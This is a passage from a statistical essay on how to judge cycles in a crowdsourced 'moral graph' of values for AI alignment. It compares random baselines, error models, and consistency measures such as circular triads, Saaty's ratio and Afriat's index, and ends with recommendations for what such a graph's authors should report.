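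The direction test removed only two of 71 edges, which is good reason to think it didn't hide many cycles. The small number of disputed edges is also better evidence of agreement than the presence of only one cycle. If participants had answered by tossing coins, a rule that dropped every edge on which at least five of 15 people opposed the majority would have removed about 63 of the 71. But the report doesn't give the number of edges that failed because the answers were too spread out, or the number of pairs that never got enough votes to become candidates.

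The agreement may also come from the stories. A language model selected the value that the narrator would grow into. If the model consistently ranked some values as wiser than others, and participants approved of most stories, the arrows would follow that ranking. The graph would then have no cycles even if participants had no shared view.

A second story written in the opposite direction would help to check this. The answers people can choose from also matter, because someone who can answer "less wise" can vote for the opposite edge, while a plain "no" may only mean that the values are parallel.

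### What coin tosses would produce

Suppose somebody draws 100 edges at random among 85 values and tosses a coin for the direction of each. There are 98,770 sets of three values, and each has about a 1 in 47,000 chance of getting all three of its edges, so the graph has 2.1 closed triads on average. Two of the eight ways to direct a triangle's edges form a cycle, which gives about half a cycle of length three. The same calculation works for longer loops:

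| Length | Loops, ignoring direction | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 0.34 |

A random graph like this one has at most one cycle of length three or four about three quarters of the time, so people with no opinions at all could easily have produced one small cycle. The absence of longer cycles is slight evidence that the participants' judgements were not random, because random graphs average about 3.6 cycles of all lengths. But long cycles often share edges and tend to appear together, so many random graphs have far fewer than the average.

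The baseline is rough because it assumes that the institute drew pairs at random, whereas the software compared values within groups of similar ones, which creates many more triangles. For example, suppose the 85 values form 17 groups of five, and all 100 edges fall inside the groups. The expected number of triangles then rises from 2 to 34, and coin tosses would produce about 8.5 cycles of length three, so a single cycle would be strong evidence that people weren't guessing.

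Contexts have the opposite effect, since edges from different contexts don't contradict one another. If the edges were assigned evenly and at random to ten contexts, the three edges of a closed triad would all share a context one time in a hundred. Similar values may well tend to share contexts, so the true figure is probably higher, but it could still be small.

Another estimate starts from the number of loops. It takes 84 edges to connect 85 values without any loop, and each further edge closes one more. If the graph is connected and no pair appears twice, its 100 edges therefore give it 16 independent loops. Suppose these are 16 separate triangles with random directions. Each is a cycle with probability 1/4, so the chance of one cycle or none is

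0.75^16 + 16 × 0.25 × 0.75^15 ≈ 6%.

Even in this case, coin tosses would match the published result about one time in 16. Longer loops make a low count more likely, because a loop of four is a cycle only one time in eight and a loop of five one time in 16. With 16 separate loops, the chance of at most one cycle is 39% for loops of four and 74% for loops of five.

The figure of 16 could also be wrong. If the graph splits into three disconnected pieces, one for each scenario that participants could choose, it has 18 loops. If 16 of the edges link pairs of values already linked in another context, the remaining 84 may form no loops, in which case no cycle of three or more values could appear, whatever people thought.

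A cycle rate would avoid some of these problems because it divides the number of cycles by the number of places where one could have formed. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes minimum standards of coherence for AI systems that apply whatever values a developer chooses. One of these standards is a low rate of cycles in a model's preferences, a measure that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025. For the moral graph, one cycle among two closed triads would give a rate of 50%, twice the 25% expected if coin tosses decided each comparison, while one among 34 would give 3%.

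### How wrong majorities turn into cycles

People who think cycles are errors can turn the rate into an estimate of how often edges are wrong. Suppose A really is wiser than B and B wiser than C, and each edge independently points the wrong way with probability e. The triad can become a cycle in two ways. Either the edge between A and C is wrong and the other two are right, which has probability e(1 − e)², or the edge between A and C is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). Together these give

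e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

The chance of a cycle is almost equal to e, the chance that an edge is wrong, when e is small. It rises to 25% when e is one half, which is the same as deciding the direction of each edge by coin toss.

How often an edge is wrong depends on the number of votes. The published graph averaged at most 15 per edge, and fewer if anyone answered "not sure" or if some answers went to pairs that never became edges. With 15 votes on every edge, the chances are:

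| True support for the right direction | Majority is wrong | Closed triad is a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 23% |
| 60% | 21% | 17% |
| 70% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With true support of 60%, a graph with two closed triads would have a third of a cycle on average, and one with 34 would have nearly six. A single cycle therefore means little in a graph with two triads. In a graph with 34, the estimate would be that about 3% of edges are wrong. Error rates up to about 16% would still be plausible even if the triads were independent, and overlapping triads are not independent.

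The formula probably overstates the risk of a cycle, because A and C are further apart than either is from B and should be easier to tell apart. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 60% support for A over B and for B over C implies 69% support for A over C. Fifteen voters then get the edge between A and C wrong 6% of the time, and the chance of a cycle falls from 17% to 8%.

Most wrong edges don't create a cycle. If only the edge between A and B is wrong, the arrows still give a consistent order: B, A, C. With 15 votes per edge and 60% support, 17% of closed triads are cycles by the formula, and another 35% contain at least one wrong edge but no cycle. A mistake in an edge that belongs to no loop can't show up as a cycle. The random graph has two closed triads, so at most about six of its 100 edges would get even this weak check from a cycle of three.

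### What the 89% agreed to

Klingefjord and colleagues also report that 89% of participants accepted their value's place between two neighbours, which is further evidence that the arrows fit together. But if a participant contributed B, and the arrows run A → B → C, the survey question leaves out the edge between A and C, which would close the triad.

Even a result of 100% would be compatible with a cycle. Imagine a graph with the arrows A → B → C → A and three participants who each contributed one of the values:

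| Contributed | Sees as less wise | Sees as wiser | Own ranking, wisest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | B, A, C |
| B | A | C | C, B, A |
| C | B | A | A, C, B |

All three have consistent rankings, and each finds their own value correctly placed. Each would reject the third edge, but nobody asks them about it. One extra question, comparing the two values next to the participant's own, would have tested this directly. With 500 participants, it could have given 33 triads about 15 answers each on the missing edge.

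In an appendix on ideology, Klingefjord and colleagues describe the 89% differently. They write that they asked people with a "less wise value" whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and that 89% did. This would be better evidence for transitivity, because the winner can be several arrows away. A participant who contributed A and accepted C as wiser would confirm the edge between A and C. But the appendix refers back to the survey about neighbours, so its wording is probably a loose description of the same question.

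Some of the agreement may reflect goodwill towards the process. Almost the same share of participants, 89.1%, felt that the process represented them well, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People who feel this way may accept any reasonable position for their value. Showing some participants their value in the wrong place, with its neighbours swapped, would have tested this. If 80% had called that position fair too, the 89% agreement would be very weak evidence that the graph places values correctly.

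### Counting the closed triads

Neither the October 2023 report nor the study gives the number of closed triads, which is the figure that would settle most of these questions. The institute released a data export of the graph along with the code that builds it, so an outsider could do the count:

1. List the pairs of values that people compared in each context, and count each pair once.
2. Count the closed triads and the longer loops, first within each context and then for the whole graph.
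3. Count the cycles among the simple majorities, before any filter removes an edge.
4. Keep the same pairs, toss a coin for the direction of each edge and count the cycles again. Repeat this a few thousand times.

The coin tosses would replace the rough baselines above with one that fits the actual graph, including its clusters. Counting the unfiltered majorities requires the votes on rejected edges as well as the finished graph. If the majorities form far fewer cycles than the coin tosses do, people agree more than chance would explain, though we can't tell from the count alone how much of that agreement comes from their own judgement and how much from the influence of the stories.

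A larger graph would also help, and the Meaning Alignment Institute has planned several. After the first trial, it wanted to cover 100 cases instead of three, with participants from around the world. By the time of the 2024 study, Klingefjord and colleagues were training a model on "a new, larger moral graph". The institute's page of current projects lists a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress. In *Wise AI*, a grant proposal for the next stage, Klingefjord planned to generate synthetic data and train an open-source model on it. He listed the risk that a moral graph might have to be bigger than expected before it improved much on existing methods.

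No one seems to have published a cycle count for a later graph. In the closing note on the grant, Klingefjord reports only that the money had come from other sources. The Meaning Alignment Institute trained *WiseLLama-8B*, released in 2024, on synthetic conversations in which a language model first identified what to pay attention to in the user's situation. The description of its training doesn't mention a moral graph. Edelman and colleagues still use the 2023 trial as their example of the method.

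If a language model supplies both the values and the judgements in a synthetic graph, the number of cycles measures how consistent that model is, so it wouldn't replace a count from people. A low number could come from a model with one fixed idea of wisdom, which could also explain the low number in the first graph.

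## How many cycles a graph can carry before its advice changes

A cycle in a moral graph does harm only if it changes the graph's advice. Whether it does depends on what the designer wants from the graph. One designer may want every value ranked from least to most wise. Another may want only the best value for each context, as Klingefjord and colleagues did. A third may want a list of acceptable values for the chatbot to choose from.

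A full ordering tolerates no cycles, because a single cycle contradicts every possible order. A best value only has to beat all the others, so cycles among the others don't matter. A list of acceptable values can itself contain a cycle, as long as every value on the list beats every value off it.

Of the 100 people in the earlier example, 65 judged A wiser than B, 75 judged B wiser than C and 60 judged C wiser than A. These majorities form a cycle, so the group has no full ordering and no best value. But A, B and C still make a good list of acceptable values, since everyone ranks D last. For D to beat even one of the three, 51 people would have to change their minds about that pair.

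### A cycle with a winner above it

Suppose somebody adds a fifth value, E, which 80 of the 100 people judge wiser than A, B and C. The other 20 place it just above D. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, so the cycle remains and there is still no full ordering. But E beats every other value, so the best value is settled. Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs, Borda's count, HodgeRank, PageRank and the maximal lottery all choose E, though they disagreed before it was added.

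The size of E's majority matters too. If only 51 people judged E wiser than A, B and C, E would still beat each of them, but Borda's count would put B first with 259 points to E's 253. E needs at least 53 supporters to win under Borda's count as well.

Without E, a change of votes on a single edge could produce a winner. A, B and C each beat D and one of the other two, so each needs only one more victory:

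| Value | Loses to | Current vote | Votes that must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40 to 60 | 11 |
| B | A | 35 to 65 | 16 |
| C | B | 25 to 75 | 26 |

If 11 of the 35 people who rank B, C, A, D swapped C and A, A would win and no other pairwise result would change. In the published moral graph, a cycle could depend on even fewer people. With 15 answers on an edge, a 60% majority is nine to six, and two people could reverse it by changing their answers.

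A cycle can also change the advice by inflating scores. PageRank's random jumps give every value the same amount, counted here as 1 point. If one value points to another and no other arrows touch them, the second scores 1.85, because it also receives 85% of the first one's score. At the end of a very long chain, the score approaches 1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + … = 6.7. Three values in a cycle with no arrows leading out also score 6.7 each, because each passes 85% of its score to the next. A value with arrows from six otherwise unconnected values would score only 6.1.

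A value could outrank one with six victories by winning a single vote inside a closed cycle. The length of the cycle makes no difference, so two values with edges pointing to each other would have the same effect. If each of the three values in the cycle also had an edge to E, their scores would drop to 1.7 and E would score 3.2. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the cycle's edges, which also prevents the inflation.

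### Counting circular triads

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the classic measure of inconsistency in 1940. To assess how reliably a judge compares pairs of things, they counted circular triads, which are sets of three in which the judgements form a cycle.

If the judgements on three values are consistent, one value beats both of the others. In a circular triad, none does. So the number of circular triads is the total number of triads minus those in which one value beats both others. For n values, this gives

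T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2,

where s is the number of others that a value beats, and the sum covers all the values. Among A, B, C and D, the first three each beat two others and D beats none, so T = 4 − (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1.

The coefficient of consistence, ζ = 1 − T/T_max, compares this count (T) with the largest possible one (T_max). For n values, T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even. With four values, T_max is 2, so the example has a coefficient of 0.5. If people compared every pair, a count of zero also rules out longer cycles, as *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes.

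The coefficient for this one cycle depends on what else is in the graph. It is 0 for A, B and C alone, 0.5 with D and 0.8 with both D and E. It would still be 0.8 if everyone ranked E last, although E wouldn't then help anyone choose among A, B and C.

For someone who wants the best value, the position of a cycle matters far more than the number of cycles. A graph of 85 values can have at most 25,585 circular triads. If the top three values form a cycle and everything else is in order, there is one circular triad and the coefficient is 0.99996, but there is no best value. If one value beats all the others, and those 84 contradict one another as much as possible, there are 24,682 circular triads and the coefficient is 0.04, but the best value is clear.

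The coefficient has no standard cutoff. Researchers usually compare the number of circular triads with the number expected under some model of chance, but this test can easily miss a small inconsistency in a large graph. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, simulated 30 items with ten comparisons of every pair and built an inconsistency into two triads. The test based on circular triads detected it 8% of the time, hardly more than the 5% expected from false alarms. Another test, which measures how badly the best-fitting scores predict the margins, detected it 82% of the time. But this second test uses the same remainder as HodgeRank, so a positive result doesn't prove that there is a cycle.

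Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, adapt the coefficient to graphs with missing pairs. They take the share of closed triads that are circular, multiply it by the total number of triads divided by T_max, and subtract the result from 1. On average, this gives the coefficient the complete graph would have, if the choice of pairs had nothing to do with how people would judge them.

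For 85 values, the multiplier is 98,770/25,585, or 3.86. One circular triad among 34 closed triads gives an estimate of 0.89. But a random graph with 100 edges has only about two closed triads, and if one of them is circular, the estimate is −0.93, which is outside the scale's range of 0 to 1. The pairs in the published graph also weren't random, because the software matched similar values.

Kendall and Babington Smith's maximum number of inconsistent triads doesn't apply when some pairs have no clear direction. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) points out that they didn't allow for ties, which raise the maximum for four items from two to four.

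### Saaty's limit of 0.10

Thomas Saaty introduced another measure in 1977 for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method in which people judge how many times better one option is than another. Their answers are consistent if the ratios multiply correctly. For example, someone who judges A twice as good as B and B three times as good as C should judge A six times as good as C.

Saaty's consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), where n is the number of options and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of ratios. This eigenvalue equals n if the table is perfectly consistent, and is larger otherwise. The consistency ratio is the index divided by its average for tables filled in at random. Saaty accepted tables with a consistency ratio below 0.10.

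With three options, λ = 1 + t + 1/t, where t is the cube root of the product of the three ratios around the cycle. If we treat the 100 people's votes as ratios, A gets 65/35 = 1.86 against B, B gets 75/25 = 3 against C, and C gets 60/40 = 1.5 against A. Their product is 8.36, so t is 2.03, λ is 3.52 and the index is 0.26. The index averages about 0.52 for random tables of three options, so the consistency ratio is 0.50, five times the limit.

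However, this ratio doesn't detect cycles. If all three majorities were 55 to 45, the votes would still form a cycle, but the ratio would be only 0.04, well within the limit. A person who says that A is three times as good as B, B three times as good as C, and A three times as good as C gets a ratio of 0.13, which is over the limit, even though all three answers fit the order A, B, C. Treating votes as ratios is also questionable, because a vote of 75 to 25 doesn't mean that B is three times as wise as C.

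The limit of 0.10 is a rule of thumb. According to *Inconsistency Ratio*, a help page for the decision software Comparion, Saaty wanted people to be about ten times more consistent than inconsistent, while leaving them some room to learn. *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices* (2021) says it is strange to apply a sharp limit to something as vague as "large inconsistency", but keeps the limit because it is well established.

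When some comparisons are missing, researchers often fill the gaps with whatever ratios make the table most consistent. This lowers the inconsistency index, so the usual limit becomes too lenient. *Refined thresholds for inconsistency* (Ágoston and Csató, 2025) gives an example with four options at the corners of a square, compared along the sides but not the diagonals. The first option is twice as good as the second, the second four times as good as the third, and the third twice as good as the fourth. The first should therefore be 16 times as good as the fourth, but the direct comparison rates it only five times as good.

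With the gaps filled, the index is 0.028. Dividing it by 0.306, the average for random tables with any two pairs missing, gives a ratio of 0.093, so the answers pass the usual limit of 0.10. But the average for random tables with these particular two pairs missing is 0.265, which raises the ratio to 0.107, above the limit. Ágoston and Csató conclude that each pattern of missing pairs needs its own limit. In a moral graph, where more than 97% of the pairs are missing, the 0.10 limit has no clear meaning.

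### Afriat's efficiency index

Economists look for cycles in what people buy. If a shopper chooses one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, they infer that she prefers the first, so several purchases can imply a cycle. Sydney Afriat proposed a measure of these departures from rationality in 1973, and *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of the field, calls it arguably the most common one.

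To compute Afriat's index, economists shrink the shopper's budgets until no cycle remains. At 90%, for example, they count a rejected basket as worse only if it would have cost no more than 90% of what she spent. The index is the highest percentage below which there are no cycles, so a perfectly consistent shopper gets 100%, or 1.

*On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example of a shopper who spends a dollar on each of two trips. The second basket would have cost 50 cents at the first trip's prices, and the first basket would have cost 80 cents at the second trip's prices. Each time she could have afforded the other basket, so her choices form a cycle. Once the budgets shrink below 80%, she can't afford the first basket on the second trip, so the cycle disappears and her Critical Cost Efficiency Index is 0.8.

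A common pass mark for the index is 0.95. The economist Hal Varian chose it for what he called "sentimental reasons", so it has no better foundation than Saaty's limit. Echenique finds the index hard to interpret and objects that it can give very different shoppers the same score. In one example, Alice follows the same preferences in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between two sets of preferences every period. Both score 0.8 because the index depends on the cycle that is hardest to break, not on how often cycles occur.

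The closest equivalent for a moral graph would be to raise the support threshold until no cycle is left. For the 100 people, this happens just above 60%, whether or not the graph contains E. This threshold measures how strong the cycle is, but not where it is or how many others there are. It also depends heavily on which comparisons are missing. A purchase gives economists a comparison with every other basket the shopper could afford, but an edge in a moral graph compares only one pair. If nobody had compared C with A, there would be no cycle and the graph would get a perfect result.

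### Many wrong edges and a good order

All three measures tend to favour graphs with few comparisons. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* (2018) points out that n − 1 well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank n options, and that any extra ones make inconsistency possible. A graph with only these comparisons is a tree, which connects all the values but can't contain a cycle, however many of its edges are wrong. Singh and Davidov prove that their main test can't detect any inconsistency in a tree, because scores can always match its margins exactly.

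Extra comparisons also make it possible to correct mistakes. In *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2007), Braverman and Mossel study a list that has a true order and in which every pair of items is compared once. Each comparison is independently wrong with the same probability, which is less than a half. Braverman and Mossel look for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons, which is Kemeny's rule with equal margins.

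They prove that this order is very likely to be close to the true one. On average, an item is out of place by at most a fixed number of positions, however long the list is, and the largest error grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. The exact order cannot be recovered, because a single unreliable comparison decides which of two neighbours comes first.

Suppose people compare every pair of 85 values and 20% of the edges, or 714, are wrong. By the earlier formula, e(1 − e), about 15,800 of the 98,770 triads (16%) are circular. The coefficient of consistence is then only 0.38, but someone could still recover a rough order of the values.

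The constants in Braverman and Mossel's proof are too large to guarantee anything for a list of 85 values, but counting victories shows why the order is recoverable. A value has 0.6 fewer victories on average for each place it drops in the true order, and chance typically changes its total by about 3.7, which moves it roughly six places. The count is therefore accurate enough to separate good values from bad ones, but not to identify the wisest.

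Now suppose people compare only 84 pairs, which link the values in a chain from least to most wise. If 20% of these edges are wrong, about 17 arrows point the wrong way. The graph has no cycles, so it looks consistent, but it is much less useful than the graph with 15,800 circular triads. About 14 values have no arrow leading to a value judged wiser. At most one of them is really the wisest, and the graph contains no other comparisons that could help to find it.

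This advantage depends on the kind of errors people make. Braverman and Mossel note that errors needn't be fully independent, as long as each comparison is more likely right than wrong, whatever mistakes occurred elsewhere. If a language model's stories consistently favour the wrong value, adding more pairs won't help.

Pokharel and colleagues show the benefit of extra comparisons in a simulation with 30 items and a coefficient of consistence of 0.86. When two rankings each used a random 20% of the pairs, they agreed on the order of just over three quarters of all pairs. Agreement rose as they used more pairs, though the coefficient stayed the same. (With every pair included, the two rankings used identical data, so they were bound to match.)

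They then had three small language models prioritise homeless households for housing and patients for emergency treatment, in four datasets. Llama's comparisons were the most consistent in all four. But when the researchers repeated the process, Qwen's rankings changed the least in all four, although its comparisons were the least consistent in three. A low number of cycles therefore doesn't show that repeating the process would give the same ranking.

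Pokharel and colleagues suggest comparing every pair in a small sample before ranking the full set. With 15 answers per pair, the published study's 1,500 answers could have covered all 91 pairs among 14 values for a single context, which would have closed 364 triads. This would have left out many participants' values but properly tested whether their judgements form cycles.

### What to report

Anyone who publishes a moral graph should report five things along with the number of cycles:

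1. **The number of closed triads in each context.** The number of longer loops belongs here too.
2. **The share of closed triads that are circular.** Coin tosses would give 25%. It is also worth checking how the share changes as the graph grows. Under a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores, Pokharel and colleagues show that it should fall quickly, because most values are then far apart and easy to compare. In their tests on language models it stayed about the same, so close calls alone don't explain those cycles.
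3. **The votes on each edge of every cycle.** Readers need the number of votes as well as the percentages to work out how many people could reverse the weakest edge.
4. **The position of each cycle.** This means naming its values and context, and stating whether another value beats them all.
5. **The winner under several methods.** If the methods disagree, designers have to decide what they care about. For example, Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda's count favours options that are widely acceptable over those with the support of a narrower majority.

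For the 100 people, the report would look like this:

| | A, B, C and D | With E |
|---|---|---|
| Closed triads | 4 | 10 |
| Circular | 1 (25%) | 1 (10%) |
| Votes on the cycle's edges | 65, 75 and 60 out of 100 | The same |
| Position of the cycle | At the top | Below E |
| Winner | A by Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs, B by Borda's count and HodgeRank, a tie by PageRank | E by all five |

Comparing methods is worthwhile even if the graph has no cycles. Csató and Bozóki (2026), in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*, describe an acyclic graph with seven options and 11 equally strong edges. One option wins all three of its comparisons, and every other option loses at least once. But least-squares scores, which HodgeRank also uses, put the unbeaten option second, behind one that it beat. Two of its three wins were over the weakest options, by smaller margins than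 the differences in scores imply, so the calculation lowers its score. Kemeny's rule would put the unbeaten option first.
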